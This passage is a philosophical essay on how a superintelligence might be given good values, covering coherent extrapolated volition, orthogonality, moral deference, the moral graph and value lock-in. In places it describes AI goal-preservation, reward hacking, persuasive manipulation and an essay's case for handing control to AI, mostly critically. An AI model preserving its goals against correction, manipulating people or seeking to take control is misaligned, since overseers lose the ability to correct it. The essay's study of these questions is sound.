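Somebody still has to design the first version of the process, and Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next round. But a process that counts only humans isn't neutral about whether other animals should count. Including animals from the start might reverse the answer on whether to keep factory farms.

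The designers also have to decide how to extrapolate. Someone who eats meat might give it up after a year among vegetarians, but keep eating it after a year among farmers. The phrase "had grown up further together" doesn't specify which year the system should simulate. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different end points, each best by its own standard. He can accept this as long as the result is a nice place to live, but judging whether it is requires another standard.

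He considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead of combining everyone's. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective process could later choose to give individuals control, but individuals with separate wishes could not rewrite the rules between them. He also worried about infants, who at six months may have no wish to grow into adults.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the main objections are that the procedure would be extremely hard to implement and that human values may not converge. To address the second, Yudkowsky wanted the system to consult a programmer or shut down safely, instead of guessing, if people's volitions were too chaotic to extrapolate. This precaution is sensible, but it means the proposal might give no answer on the questions people disagree about most.

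### Moral rightness and moral permissibility

In chapter 13 of his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a more direct instruction, which he calls moral rightness. Under this instruction, the system should use its better understanding to find out what is morally right, and do it. If it finds no moral truths that hold independently of people's opinions, it should fall back on coherent extrapolated volition or shut itself down.

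This would spare the designers from deciding whose wishes count, since the correct morality would presumably settle that. They would still have to make sure the system understood "morally right" as they meant it, and decide how sure it must be before it acts rather than falling back on something else. People might also hate the result. If the right thing were to create as much pleasure as possible, the system might turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently.

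Bostrom therefore considers a weaker instruction, moral permissibility, under which the system takes the morally permitted action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Suppose morality permits people to keep one galaxy while the system fills all the others with pleasure. They would lose almost nothing they could have used, and the total pleasure would hardly fall. But if morality always requires the best possible action, people could not keep even one galaxy, and the weaker instruction would have the same result as the stronger one.

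In *Superintelligence 24*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2015) doubts that designers need to choose between these instructions. If people care about objective morality, a system that follows their extrapolated volition will investigate it for them. If they don't, they have little motive to build a machine that obeys it. This is a good argument for starting with volition, unless people's extrapolated wishes turn out to be cruel. One commenter on Grace's post thinks moral rightness would be the better choice in that case.

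The two approaches might also amount to the same thing. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes the view that "right" means whatever our present way of making decisions would lead to if extrapolated far enough. On this view, a system that extrapolated people correctly couldn't get morality wrong. A moral realist would object that a correct extrapolation might still lead to something terrible.

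### Whether intelligence brings good values

These proposals assume that designers must give the system a reason to care about morality. Bostrom defends this assumption with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. In his example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

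In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the disagreement back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. If Hume was right, reason helps us achieve our goals but doesn't determine what they should be, so a machine could keep terrible goals however intelligent it became. Kant thought that reason itself requires moral behaviour. If he was right, Chalmers suggests, an intelligence explosion could make machines far more moral as well as far more rational than we are.

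People often argue from experience that intelligence and good values go together. The political scientist Rafizadeh says in an October 2026 newspaper column that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss a similar argument from the negative correlation between IQ and crime, and reply that such patterns may depend on features of human brains and societies that a machine needn't share. The correlation may also arise because clever people usually have more to lose by going to prison.

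*The Superwisdom Thesis*, an online essay from 2025, tries to show that the connection is unavoidable. Its argument is roughly this:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to tell better from worse.
2. Some things are objectively better, as a hexagonal honeycomb is better than a square one because it needs less wax to enclose the same area.
3. A mind that can detect this type of efficiency will detect it everywhere, including in ethics.
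4. A system that improves itself therefore can't keep a destructive goal, because it will see that the goal is worse.

The hexagon example doesn't support the conclusion. Hexagons use about 7% less material than squares, not the 15% less that *The Superwisdom Thesis* claims, but this makes them better by the standard of using as little wall as possible. Rectangles would be better for dividing a warehouse into spaces for rectangular boxes. Efficiency is always relative to a goal, and a factory that makes paperclips very efficiently doesn't show that making paperclips is a good goal.

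The essay proposes a further standard, that valuable things create or sustain complex systems whose parts work together. By this standard, turning the living world into computer hardware would destroy much value. But the parasite that causes malaria has an intricate life cycle in two hosts, and few people would want to preserve it for that reason.

An even more serious problem is that a system could recognise what is valuable and not care about it. Dung makes this point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), against several philosophers who think that moral and general intelligence develop together. He can accept that a superintelligence would write the best ethics papers in the world. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to follow its own advice, and it would have a motive to keep that goal, since changing it would lead to fewer paperclips.

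A possible reply uses moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence would know them and if internalism is correct, it seems the superintelligence must be motivated to act morally. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. But Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so these groups may overlap very little.

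Dung answers that internalism only concerns what we should call a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, an internalist will say that it didn't really judge killing to be wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting".

Humans sometimes reflect on their deepest goals and change them, so perhaps a machine would too. Dung replies that a paperclip maximiser's goal might be as basic as the human drive to breathe, which people don't reconsider. He also points out that developers train most leading systems by rewarding them, and can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, as illustrated by the boat that circled a lagoon while on fire. He leaves open whether this still holds for a system that can do nearly everything.

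Dung seems right that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. But the orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so we can't infer from it how likely bad goals are. A system trained on a huge amount of human writing might pick up human concerns, and whether it did would depend more on its training than on its intelligence.

### The regress of trust

Suppose a superintelligence does care about morality and says that it is wrong to keep pets. Most people would find this hard to believe. If they accept its moral answers only when those answers fit what they already think, they will reject this one, and the superintelligence can never correct their views. To accept its answers whatever they are, people need a reason to trust it. An obvious reason would be that its other moral answers have been good, but they could judge this only by their own moral views.

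A simple calculation shows how little we can learn from agreement alone. Assume that moral questions have right answers, each of them yes or no. People get a share $p$ of them right and the machine gets a share $q$ right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$\text{agreement} = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Suppose people and the machine answer yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. If people are right 80% of the time and the machine 90%, they agree on 74% of questions. They also agree on 74% if those accuracies are swapped, or if people are right only 20% of the time and the machine 10%. So people can't tell from the 74% figure whether to trust themselves, the machine, or neither. A machine that just repeated people's opinions would agree with them every time, while one that was always right would agree with them only as often as they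 were right.

A third judge can help people work out whether the machine is more reliable than they are, even if they don't know the right answer to any question. If the machine is right 90% of the time, people 80% and the third judge 70%, the third judge will agree with the machine on 66% of questions and with people on 62%. People could then infer that the machine was more reliable. But this works only if the third judge is right more than half the time and all three make their mistakes independently. A machine that learned from human writing would probably share many human mistakes, and whole societies have been wrong together, as they were about slavery.

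Yudkowsky considers a different safeguard, a Last Judge, who would be a broad-minded person able to look at the future the system had planned and only approve it or stop it. He isn't sure that anyone could do this well. He says even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, so they might have stopped a future better than their own. His general rule is that people shouldn't trust anything until they see that it works better than they do. The rule works for a calculator, but people don't agree on how to tell whether a system is better than they are at ethics.

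Mathematicians can accept a proof they don't understand because they agree on the rules Lean's kernel uses to check it. People have no agreed rules for checking moral arguments, and if a machine proposed some, they would still have to trust the machine.

### Reflective equilibrium

People might not have to choose between their own views and the machine's. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls recommends comparing general principles with judgements about particular cases and revising either when they conflict, until they fit together. He calls the result reflective equilibrium.

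A machine could help by finding conflicts between a person's values. Suppose a man believes it is wrong to make animals suffer for our amusement, but he also likes pugs, a breed that often struggles to breathe because people have bred it to have a flat face. When the machine points this out, he may decide that it is wrong to breed pugs. The machine has then corrected him without his having to trust it, because he can see the conflict for himself. This is an answer to the regress, and it might take him some of the way towards the machine's view of pets, though probably not as far as giving up a healthy cat.

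But as with contradictory forecasts, the conflict alone doesn't show which belief he should give up. He could keep his pugs and decide that a little suffering is acceptable. Two people who start from different judgements may reach different but equally consistent views. The machine could also influence his conclusion by choosing which conflicts to mention first, and AI systems are already better than expert debaters at changing people's minds. The method also can't help with a moral truth that no human could understand, because people couldn't check whether it fits with their other beliefs.

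### Moral testimony

People accept many facts on testimony, such as the distance to the sun, so perhaps they can accept moral claims the same way. Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills thinks that even if Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong, she lacks an important understanding of why it is wrong. She couldn't explain her view to anyone or apply the reasons to a new case, such as whether to eat oysters.

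David Enoch argues in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that we should sometimes defer to better moral judges because other people's interests are at stake. If I know that a friend is better than I am at judging whether a war is justified, following my own judgement instead increases the risk that people will die unjustly. Wanting to understand things for myself seems a poor excuse for taking that risk. If a superintelligence is wrong about one moral question in ten and I am wrong about two in ten, I will act wrongly twice as often by following my own view.

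Enoch's argument is strong if we know who is more reliable, but the regress puts this in doubt. Sarah McGrath points out that we can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window, but have no comparable way to check someone who claims to be a moral expert. We can still test a machine on facts, and moral mistakes often rest on factual ones, such as a mistake about whether fish feel pain. Someone whose view of fishing depends entirely on that fact could reasonably defer to a machine with a good record in biology. Deferring is less reasonable when the dispute is about how much a fish's pain matters.

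### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to let people correct each other instead. They define a value as a criterion someone uses to make choices and cares about for its own sake. When you pick a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, you want it to be open, but only as a means. Wanting a place where you can both talk intimately is closer to a value.

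The method starts with a difficult request someone might make to an AI system, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion.

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about what the system should pay attention to in its reply.
2. It turns the answers into short descriptions called values cards. One participant might want the system to help the girl make her own choice without imposing an agenda, and another might want it to help her find people with more life experience.
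3. Participants see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser for that situation.
4. The results form a moral graph, a network of values with links that lead from less wise values to wiser ones. Developers could later train a model to follow the values that come out on top.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three intentionally divisive questions. 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. Many also said they had a clearer idea afterwards of what mattered to them. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had told the system who the experts were.

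These results are encouraging because people seem able to recognise a value as wiser than one they already hold, much as they can follow a proof they couldn't have found. That allows some correction without blind trust. But 89% approval isn't evidence that the top values are right. A sample of Americans in 1800 might have approved just as strongly of a graph that most people would now reject. Klingefjord and colleagues also concede that their approach doesn't suit fundamentally win-lose situations, as fights over taxes or territory often are. If a superintelligence conducted the interviews, it would also be well placed to influence what people said they valued.

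### Catastrophe from omitted values

If designers can't solve these problems, they might be tempted to write down the best moral theory they know and tell the system to follow it. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce any set of moral principles we give it throughout the universe, exactly and for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It is extremely powerful and has no common sense. They then go through what it might do with some familiar theories:

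- If it had to maximise pleasure, it could fill the universe with tiny digital minds that each repeated the most pleasant possible experience. If only human pleasure counted, it could alter our brains so that lying still on the ground felt wonderful.
- If it had to minimise human suffering, it could kill everyone painlessly, since nobody would be left to suffer.
- If it had to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it could rewire people to want nothing except to lie on the ground. This would be easier than building a world that gave people what they want now, because their present desires conflict.
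- If it had to follow a rule never to harm humans, it might find itself in a situation where every option, including doing nothing, harmed someone.

Nobody who proposed these theories wanted these solutions, but the solutions fit what they wrote. The danger also grows with a system's ability. A weak system with the goal of increasing human pleasure might plant flowers in parks and suggest better films. Nearly everyone would approve, so people would conclude that its goal was safe. A stronger system with the same goal could perform the brain surgery, which would produce much more pleasure and end most of what people care about besides pleasure.

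A longer list of values might not be enough. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives. If designers got ten of them right but left out the rest, including liberty, the system might restrict people's liberty to keep them safe.

A superintelligence may well understand what its designers meant. Today's language models usually interpret vague requests sensibly, so the literal-minded genie already seems a little dated. But a system that knows what people meant will act on that knowledge only if its training has made it care about their meaning and not just about a score. The programs that won at noughts and crosses by crashing their opponents did so because they had no reason to care about the rules, not because they were confused about them.

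### Fixing values too early

The opposite danger is that designers succeed completely in giving a superintelligence their own values. Value lock-in means that one set of values gains so much power that nobody can change it later. If slave owners had built an obedient superintelligence in 1800, slavery might have lasted forever. People today probably have moral blind spots too, and Yudkowsky suggests later generations may be horrified by something that seems normal to us, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages.

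In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) ask how an AI programmed by Archimedes, with no more moral expertise than he had, could have recognised any of our ethics as progress instead of just change. Archimedes couldn't have listed the improvements in advance. At most, he could have given the AI a method that might improve its values.

Letting values change freely isn't safe either. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) describes a trade-off between locking in a mistaken morality and drifting away from anything we would recognise as valuable. It proposes fixing a few fundamentals and allowing everything else to change. If the fixed part were everyone's freedom to criticise the system, future people could abolish almost any practice they came to think was wrong, but they couldn't ban criticism. That seems a good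 thing to fix, though it is a value judgement made now by people who may be mistaken.

Coherent extrapolated volition is partly an attempt to avoid both dangers by having a superintelligence act on the values people would grow into instead of those they have. But the superintelligence would still need a standard for which changes count as growth, just as people need one to tell education from a drug that makes them content with anything.

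### Whether to hand decisions over

In November 2026, after Claude and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, argued against letting machines take charge. Business Today quotes him as saying, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He doubts that people could keep control of machines that improved themselves without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans. He also calls it lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is whether it will be safe. He wants developers to build technology that gives people more control over their lives. Meta is one of the companies developing the most advanced AI, so its choices will show how seriously it takes his argument.

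*The Superwisdom Thesis* claims instead that trying to control a superintelligence is the greatest danger, because control would preserve human limitations in a much more powerful form. Giving up control is only safe if the argument about intelligence and value is correct. If it is wrong, people would have removed their safeguards against a system that didn't care about them.

A government could also choose an arrangement between full control and a handover, such as asking a superintelligence for moral arguments and leaving the decision to a parliament. If the arguments turned out to be bad, parliament could change its mind, which it couldn't do once the superintelligence was in charge. But parliament may reject good advice, and a persuasive adviser may end up making most of the decisions anyway.

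The economist Jakub Growiec argued in January 2026 that a superintelligence in control would lead to a good future only if it pursued humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He thinks there is probably a fact about what this volition is, but that people will never know it completely, and that nobody knows how to make a machine pursue it. He would prefer to develop AI only while it complements human work and obeys people, and to stop there until someone can prove that its goals match ours. But he doubts this plan can succeed, because nobody knows at what point AI would stop complementing human work or obeying people, and people may find out that it has passed that point only when it is too late.

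Growiec also suspects, though he says he can't prove it, that refusing to give up control is part of humanity's volition. If so, a machine that followed this volition correctly would give control back. Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this, since the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes required it. If the machine stayed in charge, either Growiec was wrong about what people want or the machine wasn't doing what they want. The machine could offer its extrapolation as evidence that Growiec was wrong, but people would have to trust the machine to accept that evidence.
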